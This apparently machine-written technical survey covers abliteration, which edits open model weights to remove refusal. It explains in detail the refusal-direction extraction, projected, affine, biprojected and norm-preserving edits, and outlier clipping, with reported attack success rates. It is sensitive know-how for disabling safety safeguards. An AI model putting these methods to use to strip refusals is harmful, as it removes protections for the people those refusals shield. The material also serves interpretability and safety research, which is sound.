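# Refinements of abliteration beyond a single refusal direction

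## Plain abliteration and where it falls short

Abliteration edits the weights of an open language model, without ordinary training, so that the model stops refusing requests. The developer FailSpy coined the word in 2024 from "ablation" and "obliteration", according to *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026). The original method finds one direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusal and removes it from the weights. This works surprisingly well for such a small change, but it leaves some refusals in place and sometimes damages the model, and some users report that it works badly on recent models. Later methods try to fix these problems, and their developers disagree about what causes them.

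A model has open weights when its developer publishes the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model privately and change it. They can change whether it refuses requests because refusal is added late in training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which show a refusal of a harmful request. Many then train it further on preferences between pairs of answers, either through a separate reward model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly on the pairs (direct preference optimisation).

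People could already undo this with more fine-tuning, but that requires gradient-based training and usually examples of harmful answers. Abliteration requires a few hundred prompts and no example answers.

### The residual stream and the refusal direction

A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as a learned encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each token's vector separately. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, then

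x̃ = x + Attention(x), and x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

After the last layer the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

In a standard transformer layer, the attention block ends by multiplying by its output projection matrix, and the MLP block ends by multiplying by its down-projection matrix. Apart from bias terms, everything the layer writes to the residual stream passes through these two matrices, so they are the ones to edit to keep a direction out of the stream.

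The usual way to find that direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream near the end of each prompt, where the model is about to answer, and average within each set. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives the difference-in-means vector, and dividing that vector by its length gives a unit vector r, the candidate refusal direction.

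This procedure doesn't guarantee that r represents only refusal. If the harmful prompts concern hacking and the harmless ones concern cooking, the difference between them also includes the difference in subject. Petrov tried to fix this on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model by contrasting each category of harmful prompt with harmless prompts on the same subject. The resulting directions removed at most one of ten test refusals, while directions from ordinary unmatched prompts removed all ten at six different layers.

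Petrov thinks matching leaves a difference too short to have an effect. But the standard edit scales r to length one, so the length of the difference shouldn't matter. A noisier estimate of the direction seems at least as likely an explanation. The experiment used only one small model and ten test prompts, so it mostly shows that a purer contrast doesn't automatically give a better direction.

### Removing the direction

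Directional ablation subtracts from an activation x whatever part of it lies along r:

x′ = x − r rᵀx.

Here rᵀx is a single number, the amount of r in x. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with a harmful mean of (4, 5) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean contains 6.4 units of r and the harmless mean 1.4. Subtracting those amounts moves both means to the same point, (0.16, −0.12). This removes the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, as intended, but it also has the side effect of moving the harmless mean. With thousands of dimensions the relative damage is usually far smaller, but the side effect remains, and several later methods try to reduce it.

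Ablating activations means interfering with the model every time it runs. The weight form makes the change permanent. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream,

W ← W − λ r rᵀW,

where λ sets the strength and λ = 1 removes the direction completely. Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the same r. Then rᵀW is (3, 2), and the edited matrix has rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). The input (1, 1) used to produce (3, 4), which lies entirely along r, and now produces (0, 0). The input (1, −1) used to produce (−1, 2) and now produces (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r. Whatever goes in, nothing along r comes out.

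At full strength the two forms are exactly equivalent, provided the editor changes everything that writes to the stream. If neither the stream nor a block's output has a component along r, their sum has none either, so by induction the stream never gains one. The embedding matrix also writes to the stream, since it supplies each token's starting vector. An edit confined to the two matrices in each layer therefore leaves the embedding's contribution along r unchanged.

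The change to W is also a low-rank edit. In the example, the edit has rank one because the two columns subtracted from W, 3r and 2r, are multiples of the same vector. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but a rank-one change to it takes only 8,000 numbers to write down. A rank-50 change takes 400,000 numbers and can alter the matrix's output along up to 50 independent directions.

### What Arditi and colleagues showed

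Abliteration builds on the work of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each layer and token position after the instruction. They then used separate validation prompts to choose a single vector. Removing it had to suppress refusal while leaving behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusal. They excluded the layers closest to the output, where an edit might only block the words that open a refusal.

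The removal test ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unedited models refused nearly all of these, but ablation sharply reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers. The addition test added the vector at one layer while each model responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

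The addition test makes the result persuasive. Damage to a model could stop it from refusing for many uninteresting reasons, but it's hard to see how damage would make it refuse, in fluent prose, to answer a question about yoga.

"Single direction" here meant that one vector per model, taken from one layer and one position, was enough to switch refusal off across the whole network and enough to switch it on. This doesn't show that no other vector can do the same, or that refusal has no other components. Arditi and colleagues called their result "more of an existence proof" and said that their way of extracting the direction was probably not the best one. They also left open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Much of the later argument about whether refusal is "really" one-dimensional concerns stronger claims than theirs.

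In their tests, abliteration had little effect on capability across most standard benchmarks. The average drop was under one percentage point, though Qwen 7B and Yi 34B were clear exceptions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Some of its questions involve conspiracies and stereotypes, so some change is unsurprising in a model that no longer declines such topics.

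### How to measure an edit

An editor wants two things: fewer refusals on harmful prompts, and no change anywhere else.

The common measure of unwanted change is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the original model gives token i the probability P(i) and the edited model gives it Q(i), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the edit lowers the probability of tokens that were likely under the original. For example, if the original model starts its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, an edit that shifts this to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of about 0.04, and a shift to 50% and 50% gives about 0.37.

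Most tools compute KL divergence only on the first token of answers to harmless prompts, because this takes little compute. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1.0 as a significant shift.

Counting refusals by phrase matching, which searches each response for stock wording, is fast but makes mistakes in both directions. Arditi and colleagues searched for twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". An edited Qwen 72B opened one answer with a refusal phrase and then supplied the harmful content, so the search counted it as a refusal. An edited Llama 3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it isn't. That answer had no refusal phrase, so the search did not count it as a refusal, even though it was harmless.

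A refusal judge is a second language model that labels a response as a refusal or not. WildGuard, a widely used one, can in principle detect refusals phrased in unfamiliar words. Llama Guard 2, which Arditi and colleagues ran alongside their phrase search, judges harmfulness instead. It labels responses safe or unsafe, so it would label the flat-Earth answer safe whether or not it counts as a refusal.

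### Four complaints

Removing a single refusal direction can leave some refusals in place. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed one difference-in-means direction from Qwen2.5 7B, which raised the attack success rate from 1% to 65%. Removing five directions found by a different procedure raised it to 96%. On the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the corresponding figures were 80% and 94%. As a control, Winninger ablated up to ten random directions in Qwen3 8B and 14B, and refusal did not change. On the 1.7B model, however, random ablation raised the success rate from 22% to 45%, so part of the gain there may come from general disruption rather than from removing refusal specifically.

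The original experiments had already shown a similar result on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack success rate for the edited Llama 2 7B was 79.9% with no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 22.6% with the model's default one. The default prompt asks for safe answers, but its wording can't fully explain the drop, because the same prompt barely affected an edited Qwen 7B. Whatever the cause, Arditi and colleagues had not removed everything in Llama 2 that leads to a refusal.

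Ordinary users worry most about lost capability. Young (2025) compared four abliteration tools and found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed by between +1.51 and −18.81 percentage points depending on the tool and model. The two-dimensional example shows two ways capability could be lost. The edit moved the harmless mean along with the harmful one. It also shrank the rows of the weight matrix, one to about half its length and the other to about a quarter. In a real network such changes are much smaller, but they pass on to later layers that were trained on inputs of a certain size.

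Plain abliteration also requires choosing which layer supplies the direction, which layers to edit and how strongly. In the early tools, users usually made these choices by trial and error. This was less of a problem in the original paper, which had an automatic rule for choosing the direction. In Petrov's experiment with unmatched prompts, all six successful layers removed every test refusal, but the resulting divergence ranged from just under 0.005 to about 0.046. Two users could therefore both remove every refusal even though one did roughly ten times as much damage as the other.

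Finally, plain abliteration seems to fail outright on some newer models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, an open-source tool that searches automatically for abliteration settings, has called directional ablation "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. The most careful test so far is in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which used Heretic to edit ten models and WildGuard to label their responses to 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. After a plain difference-in-means edit, the share of these prompts that the models still refused ranged from 21% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for Gemma-4-31B. The unedited Gemma-4-31B refused 89%, so the edit did not reduce its refusals.

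These numbers come from a limited search that also had to keep first-token KL at or below 0.1, so someone who put in more effort might remove more refusal. The later Mistral Small model kept slightly less refusal than its predecessor, so newer models are not always harder to abliterate.

### Competing diagnoses

Some researchers keep the single direction but consider it impure. In *Projected Abliteration*, Lai (2025) argues that the mean difference mixes a push towards refusal with a push away from ordinary helpful behaviour, and that an edit should remove only the push towards refusal. Lai had seen plain abliteration leave Gemma 3 12B unable to write grammatical sentences. A closely related view is that the direction is fine and the harm comes from changing the magnitude of the weights.

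Others think one direction is not enough, because different kinds of harmful request trigger refusal along different directions. The evidence for this is mixed. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different types of refusal. But ablating a single direction built from a mixture of all eleven of their refusal sets suppressed refusal broadly across categories and models, so the types share a large common component.

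Heretic was built on the more practical idea that people choose the settings badly and a computer can choose them better. Weidmann's later method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), does not use refusal directions. It fits each edited matrix so that harmful prompts produce the same outputs as harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers who work with them suspect that a direction in the residual stream is too coarse a target. Some practitioners accept the damage from editing and train the model afterwards to repair it.

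The rest of the network may also counteract the edit. Later layers can partly compensate for what the edit removed from earlier ones. Some recent models, including Gemma-4-31B, rescale a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of the removed direction.

Comparing the methods' results can't easily show which of these diagnoses is right, because the methods also differ in the rank of their edits, what they optimise and the settings they search over (Young, 2026). If ARA, which makes rank-50 edits, beats a rank-one projection on some model, the reason might be that refusal in that model occupies many directions, or that a higher-rank edit can change the weights in more ways.

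## The view that one direction is enough if it is cleaned first

The difference-in-means direction captures differences in subject and wording as well as refusal. On this view, plain abliteration damages the model because it removes all three together, and the remedy is to take subject and wording out of the direction before editing the weights.

### Is the direction really mixed?

The usual choice of prompts is one reason to expect a mixture. *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs*, which replicates the result of Arditi and colleagues on a small Qwen model, notes that the harmful prompts are typically compared with harmless ones on unrelated subjects. The mismatch is also uneven, because some harmless prompts do share a subject with harmful requests. Petrov ran a classifier over 400 prompts from a popular harmless set and found 859 matches with categories of harmful request,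 counting a prompt once for each category it matched. A cybersecurity tutorial, for example, matched hacking.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model represents how harmful a request is separately from whether it will refuse. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction with the residual stream at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. Harmful requests that the model mistakenly accepted lay close to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but close to accepted harmless requests at the end of the whole prompt. So the stream seems to represent harmfulness at the earlier token and refusal at the later one.

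This gives two directions, one from each position, and adding either to a harmless request makes the model refuse. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

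A commenter on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model which answers "No" here hasn't declined to answer, so the refusal direction may have failed to cause a real refusal. The authors accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that carry the meaning of refusal. This makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents, but harmfulness still seems to be distinct from it. The later paper *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and trains models to link them.

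I think this is weaker support for cleaning than it first appears.

People who abliterate models usually measure the refusal direction near the end of the prompt, where refusal is already the dominant signal. At least in Llama 2, this direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with the harmfulness direction, so it contains little harmfulness to remove. The arguments for removing other signals are stronger.

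### Projected abliteration

Lai's proposal in *Projected Abliteration* concerns the harmless mean. Write a for the harmless mean, h for the harmful mean and r = h − a for their difference, before any scaling. If â is a scaled to length one, r splits into a part along the harmless mean and a part perpendicular to it:

r = (r·â)â + r⊥, so r⊥ = r − (r·â)â.

Projected abliteration scales r⊥ to length one and removes it from the weights in the usual way. Because r⊥ is perpendicular to a, removing it leaves the harmless mean unchanged.

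Lai came to this after measuring Gemma 3 12B, where r had a positive cosine similarity with the harmful mean and a negative one with the harmless mean. He took the opposite signs as evidence that r combines a push towards refusal with one away from compliance, and he saw no reason to interfere with compliance that the developer had already tuned.

The signs don't establish this, though. When two vectors have the same length but different directions, their difference always has a positive dot product with one and a negative dot product with the other. Two means of similar length would therefore give Lai's pattern whatever the model was doing. The better argument for projection is its effect on harmless prompts.

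Suppose the harmless mean is (10, 0) and the harmful mean is (9, 3), so that r = (−1, 3). Plain ablation leaves the harmful mean at (9, 3), because its product with r is 9 × (−1) + 3 × 3 = 0. The harmless mean's product with r is −10, and the squared length of r is 10, so ablation subtracts −1 times r and moves the harmless mean to (9, 3) as well. The edit removes the difference between the means by making the average harmless prompt look like the average harmful one.

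Projection first removes the part of r that lies along (10, 0), which leaves r⊥ = (0, 3). Ablating r⊥ keeps the harmless mean at (10, 0) and moves the harmful mean to (9, 0), so the two means then differ only in length. Most current models rescale the stream to a standard length before each block, so in this example the next block would receive the same input for both means.

Even in this extreme case, the protection covers only the harmless mean, so an individual harmless prompt at (11, 1) still moves to (11, 0). The protection is also exact only at the layer that supplied the means. Lai applied each direction across a span of layers, and the harmless mean differs at each layer.

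### An objection, and the evidence so far

In the comments under *Projected Abliteration*, the developer of an automated abliteration tool reported that the tool converged on slightly worse scores with projection. The tool searched for settings that gave few refusals and a low KL divergence. The developer added that this result didn't show the idea to be wrong in general.

The commenter was more sceptical of the theory. Instruction training pairs harmless prompts with compliant answers and harmful prompts with refusals. It never includes non-compliance that isn't refusal, so the commenter saw no reason for a model to represent the two separately. The commenter also argued that if r does include a push away from compliance, removing that push should make the model more compliant, which is what an editor wants.

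Lai replied that the problem arises with harmless prompts, where plain abliteration shifts the model away from a state that training had optimised. He suggested that this might cause "overcompliance", and perhaps hallucination, but he had no measurements of either.

On harmless prompts, the worked example supports Lai. Ablation removes each activation's component along r. For the harmless mean, that component is negative, so removing it moves the harmless mean towards the harmful one. The commenter was right that subtracting r from the harmful mean would move it to the harmless mean, but ablation doesn't subtract a fixed vector. The commenter's point about training is a fair criticism of Lai's two-push explanation, but projection only requires that the harmless mean be worth preserving.

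There isn't much evidence on whether projection helps in practice. Lai reported that the edited Gemma answered harmful test prompts, often with disclaimers, but gave no refusal rates or capability scores. Heretic's standard direction-based edit now includes projection, but it also restores the length of each weight row. Young tested only the two steps together, and notes that both are documented mostly in blog posts.

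### Moving activations to the harmless level

Another way to protect the harmless mean is to keep r and change the value to which the edit sets each activation's component along r. Plain ablation sets this component to zero, which makes sense only if zero means "no refusal". In the example, the component is about −3.2 for the harmless mean and zero for the harmful mean, so zero is the level at which the model refuses.

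Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, therefore measure from a reference point. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the harmless mean's own component along r. With u for r scaled to length one, their edit is

x′ = x − u uᵀx + u uᵀa.

This sets every activation's component along r to that of the harmless mean. The harmless mean stays at (10, 0), and the harmful mean moves to the same point.

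| Edit | Harmless mean, originally (10, 0) | Harmful mean, originally (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | (9, 3) | (9, 3) |
| Projected ablation | (10, 0) | (9, 0) |
| Affine edit | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

Adding a multiple of r makes the edit adjustable. The model should comply when the multiplier is 0 and refuse when it is 1, whatever the prompt. Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open models, with Llama 3 70B judging refusals. On Llama 3 8B, control was good but imperfect, because the best multipliers were slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. They also tried LEACE, a more thorough method of erasing a concept from activations, but it didn't improve control and often made it worse.

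Marshall and colleagues got their most striking result from an RWKV model, which processes text through a recurrent state instead of standard attention. Plain ablation made the model produce strings of numbers and word fragments, while the affine edit left it coherent and compliant, so the constant in the affine edit can matter a great deal. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, since the 13 that Arditi and colleagues edited without the constant mostly kept their capabilities. For Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues mainly compare the affine edit with adding a vector, not with plain ablation.

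Marshall and colleagues edit activations while the model runs, and their edit is also hard to make permanent, as abliteration requires. The edit adds a constant, which multiplying by a matrix can't do, so a permanent version needs a bias term, and the output matrices of most open models don't have one. Projected abliteration needs only the existing matrices.

### The outliers in Gemma 3

Lai found that a few entries in Gemma 3's activations were far larger than the rest, which made the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts look almost parallel. This problem affects the refusal direction before any edit is chosen. The ungrammatical output he saw after plain abliteration came from a direction calculated without dealing with these entries.

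A three-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Let the harmless mean be (1000, 1, 0) and the harmful mean (990, 0, 1), with the refusal signal in the two small coordinates. The difference is (−10, −1, 1). The first coordinate, the outlier, varies by only 1% between the means but accounts for 98% of the difference's squared length. Ablating this direction moves the harmless mean to about (20, −97, 98), which is very different from the activations that later layers were trained on.

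Lai fixed this by clipping each activation before averaging, replacing the most extreme entries with a maximum value. If the maximum in the example is 5, the means become (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), and their difference is (0, −1, 1), which keeps the refusal signal without the outlier. Clipping affects only the measurement, so the model still has its large activations when it runs.

Lai also had to calculate in 32-bit precision. Between 512 and 1,024, the 16-bit format of Gemma 3's published weights can represent only multiples of four, so rounding an outlier can introduce an error larger than the signal. A Mistral Nemo model of similar size needed no clipping. Lai attributed the outliers to the activation function in Gemma 3's MLP blocks, but did not test this.

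Projection would also have fixed the three-dimensional example. The harmless mean there points almost entirely along the outlier, so removing the part of r that lies along the mean also removes nearly all of the outlier. Clipping and projection may therefore have some of the same effects. Lai's successful edit used both, and his results don't show how much each contributed.

Abhishek Mishra's LessWrong post *One Coordinate Breaks Abliteration on Gemma-3* (September 2026) concerns the same failure. Young cites it and Lai's work for the explanation that outliers dominate the estimated direction. This may not explain the failure on Gemma-4-31B, because Young found outlying channels in the normalisation step of Gemma-2-27B as well, and plain abliteration did not fail on that model. Young also ran every search with clipping switched off, so clipping might have helped with Gemma 4.

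### Cleaning against many concepts

In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) tries to protect many vectors, rather than the single one that projected abliteration protects. He argues that the refusal direction overlaps with abilities such as logic and coding, and with features of style such as negative commands. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.22 with a logic direction and 0.18 with a coding direction.

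Each of these "concept atoms" is itself a difference-in-means, usually from 10 to 15 prompts that involve the concept and a similar number that don't. Cristofano places the atoms to be protected in the columns of a matrix A and finds the combination of them that best predicts r:

ŵ = the w that minimises ‖r − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The cleaned direction is r − Aŵ. The penalty λ keeps the coefficients from becoming very large when several atoms are nearly parallel. With a single atom of length one, the formula leaves λ/(1 + λ) of the original overlap, so a larger penalty removes less of it. If λ is zero and the only atom is the harmless mean, the formula is Lai's projection.

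Cristofano compared this method with standard ablation on five models, measuring first-token KL on Wikipedia passages rather than harmless requests. The KL figures therefore aren't comparable with those from most other tools.

| Model | Refusal before editing | Refusal, standard | Refusal, cleaned | KL, standard | KL, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.622 | 0.018 |
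| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.088 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.8% | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.337 | 0.016 |
| Ministral-3B | 95.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.097 | 0.018 |
| Ministral-14B | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0% | 0.723 | 0.026 |

The differences are large, but cleaning may not have caused them. The full method also repeats the edit several times. After each pass, it computes a new direction from the prompts the model still refuses and removes that too. It also uses its own rule to set the strength of the edit. Cristofano reports no run that adds only the cleaning step to standard ablation.

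The repeated passes may weaken the claim that one direction is enough, because an edit that removes a new direction on each pass can end up removing several. In the 2B model, the first direction overlapped mostly with a "deception" atom. By the third pass, that overlap had largely gone and an atom for uncertainty dominated, as the model's responses changed from stating that it wasn't allowed to answer to stating that it didn't know. The edit could therefore succeed because refusal occupies more than one direction.

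Another of Cristofano's figures raises doubts about how much cleaning contributes. On the first pass, at the layer he analysed in the 2B model, the atoms explained only about 3.5% of the variance in the refusal direction. If cleaning removes no more than that, the cleaned direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the original. A small overlap can do real damage where activations are very large, as the Gemma example shows, but so small a change seems unlikely to explain most of a 34-fold reduction in KL divergence.

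Cristofano's evidence on capability is encouraging but indirect, because it relies on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text (lower is better). After the full edit, perplexity rose by at most 0.044 on school maths problems and fell on programming problems in all five models. He gives no corresponding figures for standard ablation, and acknowledges that perplexity does not replace testing what the edited models can do.

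### Cleaning through the choice of prompts

Petrov tried to remove any unwanted differences in subject from the direction by matching the subjects before subtracting, which should be the simplest remedy. This failed, and he concluded that the subject component is harmless and even useful. Cristofano holds almost the opposite view, that unrelated components cause much of the damage.

Petrov's measurements leave the disagreement unresolved. He built 18 pairs of prompts, each pair on a single subject, with one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered. He then compared the activation differences with his extracted directions. The unmatched directions captured 68.9% of the refusal signal on average, against 60.2% for a version of the matched ones. If matching had produced purer directions, they should have captured more of this signal, since the test pairs were also matched by subject.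 The lower figure fits better with matching having produced a noisy estimate of the refusal direction.

Subtracting the matched harmless prompts may also have removed some of the refusal signal, because a harmless question about penetration testing, for example, could partly activate refusal. Petrov didn't test this. He also removed seven directions at once in the unmatched condition and nine in the matched one, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a single clean direction would be enough.

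### Protecting the inputs instead

All the methods so far change what a matrix can write to the residual stream. A null-space constraint limits which inputs the edit can affect. It comes from AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts in a model without disturbing others. The editor collects the inputs that a matrix receives on prompts whose behaviour should stay the same, and puts the main directions of those inputs in the columns of V. If ΔW is the planned change to the matrix, the constrained change is

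ΔW(I − VVᵀ).

The edit now has no effect on any input that lies entirely within the protected directions. Suppose the harmless inputs all lie along (1, 0), so that direction is protected. The edit then acts on a harmful input of (1, 1) only through the remaining part, (0, 1). If the harmful input is (1, 0.1) instead, only (0, 0.1) remains, and the edit has a tenth of the effect. The more harmful and harmless inputs have in common, the more the constraint blocks the removal of refusal. Young thinks this overlap is likely in newer models.

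Cristofano also appeals to AlphaEdit, but his method protects outputs. If the cleaned direction is perpendicular to the protected concepts, the edit does not change matrix outputs made up only of those concepts. The protection works only to the extent that the atoms cover what the model needs, and he acknowledges that a hand-picked list may miss something.

Young planned to test a null-space version of abliteration, but an audit found that the available code applied the constraint to the outputs, where it doesn't give the intended guarantee, and edited some attention matrices in the wrong space. Young dropped the method from the comparison, so there are no figures there on how much refusal a correct version would leave.

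## Keeping the size of the weights while changing their direction

Projected abliteration fully protects the harmless mean at only one layer. In *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* (2025), Lai uses biprojection to extend this protection to every edited layer, and changes the weight edit so that each row of the matrix keeps its original length.

### Biprojection and the refusals that came back

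Biprojection starts from the projected direction r⊥, which is perpendicular to the harmless mean at the layer that supplied it. Before applying this direction to another layer, it also removes the part that lies along that layer's own harmless mean. If r⊥ has length one and t is the other layer's harmless mean scaled to length one, the direction to remove there is

r⊥ − (r⊥·t)t,

again scaled to length one. Lai takes directions from a few layers and applies each to a run of nearby layers. Giving every layer its own refusal direction sounds more natural, but it worked less well in his experiments, and he doesn't know why.

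After this change, the edited model began to refuse some harmful requests again. Lai later attributed this to self-repair, in which other layers compensate for a damaged one. According to Lai, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) by McGrath and colleagues found that when a single layer is ablated, the others restore about 70% of the original computation. He concludes that an edit has to cover many layers at once, and that the number of edited layers roughly controls how much refusal remains.

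Self-repair may well limit single-layer edits, but it's a doubtful explanation for these refusals. Lai already edited a span of layers when he used projected abliteration, so the other layers could have compensated about as easily then. Also, layers that can no longer write along a direction could rebuild refusal only along a different one.

There may be a simpler, geometric explanation. Suppose r⊥ is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the other layer's harmless mean points along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their dot product is 0.48, so biprojection turns the direction away from r⊥ to remove the overlap. If that layer produces an output entirely along r⊥, the edit leaves 48% of its length. The more a refusal direction overlaps with the harmless mean at the edited layer, the more of the refusal component biprojection leaves behind. Lai reports no experiment that separates the two explanations. Young also lists self-repair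 as a possible reason some models resist editing, but did not measure it.

### Why removing a direction changes the size of the weights

Row i of a weight matrix W computes entry i of the output. With r scaled to length one and rᵢ for its entry i, full-strength ablation changes that row to

Wᵢ − rᵢ(rᵀW).

Individual rows can get longer or shorter, but the sum of their squared lengths always falls, by the squared length of rᵀW.

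If W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and r = (0.6, 0.8), then rᵀW is (1.8, 0.8). Ablation reduces rᵀW to zero, as intended, but it also changes the rows of W to (1.92, −0.48) and (−1.44, 0.36), with lengths of about 1.98 and 1.48. The first row was three times as long as the second before ablation and is only a third longer afterwards.

This could matter because of the normalisation steps between blocks. The usual one, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

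y = γ ⊙ x / rms(x),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If an edit halved the entire residual stream, the division would cancel the change. It can't cancel an uneven change, such as one entry shrinking relative to the others, or one block's output shrinking relative to what earlier blocks have written. The model learned its gains, and the weights that follow them, for the original proportions. Lai argues that plain ablation disturbs these proportions, though he doesn't measure by how much.

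### The norm-preserving edit

Lai separates each row into a length and a direction and edits only the direction. The editor first scales r to length one. For each row, the editor then records the length mᵢ and divides the row by it, which gives a matrix Ŵ whose rows all have length one. Next comes ordinary ablation, applied to Ŵ instead of W:

Ŵ′ = Ŵ − α r rᵀŴ,

where α is the strength. This shortens or lengthens the rows again, so the editor rescales each to length one and finally multiplies it by its recorded length:

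new Wᵢ = mᵢ Ŵ′ᵢ / ‖Ŵ′ᵢ‖.

Practitioners call this edit MPOA when they combine it with projection against the harmless mean.

In the example, dividing by the row lengths turns W into the identity matrix. Ablation gives the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and rescaling these to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying by the original lengths gives (2.4, −1.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The rows again have lengths 3 and 1, but rᵀW is now (0.8, −0.6). Its length has fallen from 1.97 to 1.0, so about half of the matrix's output along r remains.

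No edit could make the output along r zero in this example while keeping the original row lengths. The output is zero only if 0.6 times the first row plus 0.8 times the second is zero, so the first row must be exactly a third longer than the second. A matrix with thousands of rows usually has enough freedom to meet both requirements, but Lai's steps don't ensure that the output along r is still zero after restoring the lengths.

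How much output along r remains depends on the factor mᵢ/‖Ŵ′ᵢ‖ by which the last two steps multiply each row. At full strength, Ŵ′ has no output along r, and multiplying every row by the same factor would keep it that way. The factors are nearly equal when the original rows have similar lengths and r is spread thinly over many entries, so that ablation barely changes any one row. If the rows point in unrelated directions and vary in length by about 10%, roughly a tenth of the original output along r would remain.

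The leftover is much larger when r is concentrated in a few entries. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so its rows have equal lengths, and r is approximately (0.995, 0.1). Ablation shrinks the first row to a tenth of its length, and restoring the row lengths makes it ten times longer. rᵀW then keeps about 90% of its original length, although different inputs now produce the output along r. This is a particular risk in models with large outliers, such as Gemma 3.

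Rescaling thousands of rows by different factors can also change the matrix in many independent directions, so the total change is no longer rank one. Lai describes the method as a rank-one modification, which is true of the ablation step alone. In the example, the total change has rank two, the maximum for a matrix of that size. Heretic stores the edit as a rank-three approximation, so the models that Young tested kept their original row lengths only approximately.

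### Keeping rows is not keeping outputs

The length of a row gives the typical size of one output entry only if the inputs point in random directions, and a trained model's inputs don't. In the example, the norm-preserving edit keeps both rows at their original lengths but still changes the size of the output. For the input (0.8, −0.6), the original output has length 2.47. Plain ablation reduces this to 2.28, while the norm-preserving edit raises it to 3.16. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the norm-preserving edit reduces the output's length from 1.97 to zero.

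A reflection, on which Lai based his later variant ORBA (March 2026), preserves the outputs instead. The standard reflection is

x′ = x − 2r rᵀx,

which is the plain edit at twice full strength. It reverses the part of x along r and leaves the rest alone, so x keeps its length exactly. Applied to the example matrix, a reflection preserves the length of every output but changes the row lengths from 3 and 1 to about 1.28 and 2.89.

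A pure reflection reverses the sign of the output along r but keeps its full size, so it pushes the model away from refusal as strongly as the original weights pushed it towards refusal. No linear map that preserves every length can remove a direction, because removing a direction means sending non-zero vectors along it to zero. Deleting refusal therefore requires some change in the size of the outputs.

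### The scores for Gemma 3 12B

Lai tested the method on Gemma 3 12B and reported UGI and NatInt scores from the UGI Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. He treats UGI as a measure of how uncensored a model is and NatInt as a measure of its reasoning.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | UGI | NatInt |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 19.58 | 18.72 |
| Plain abliteration | 32.08 | 18.64 |
| Norm-preserving, biprojected | 32.61 | 21.33 |

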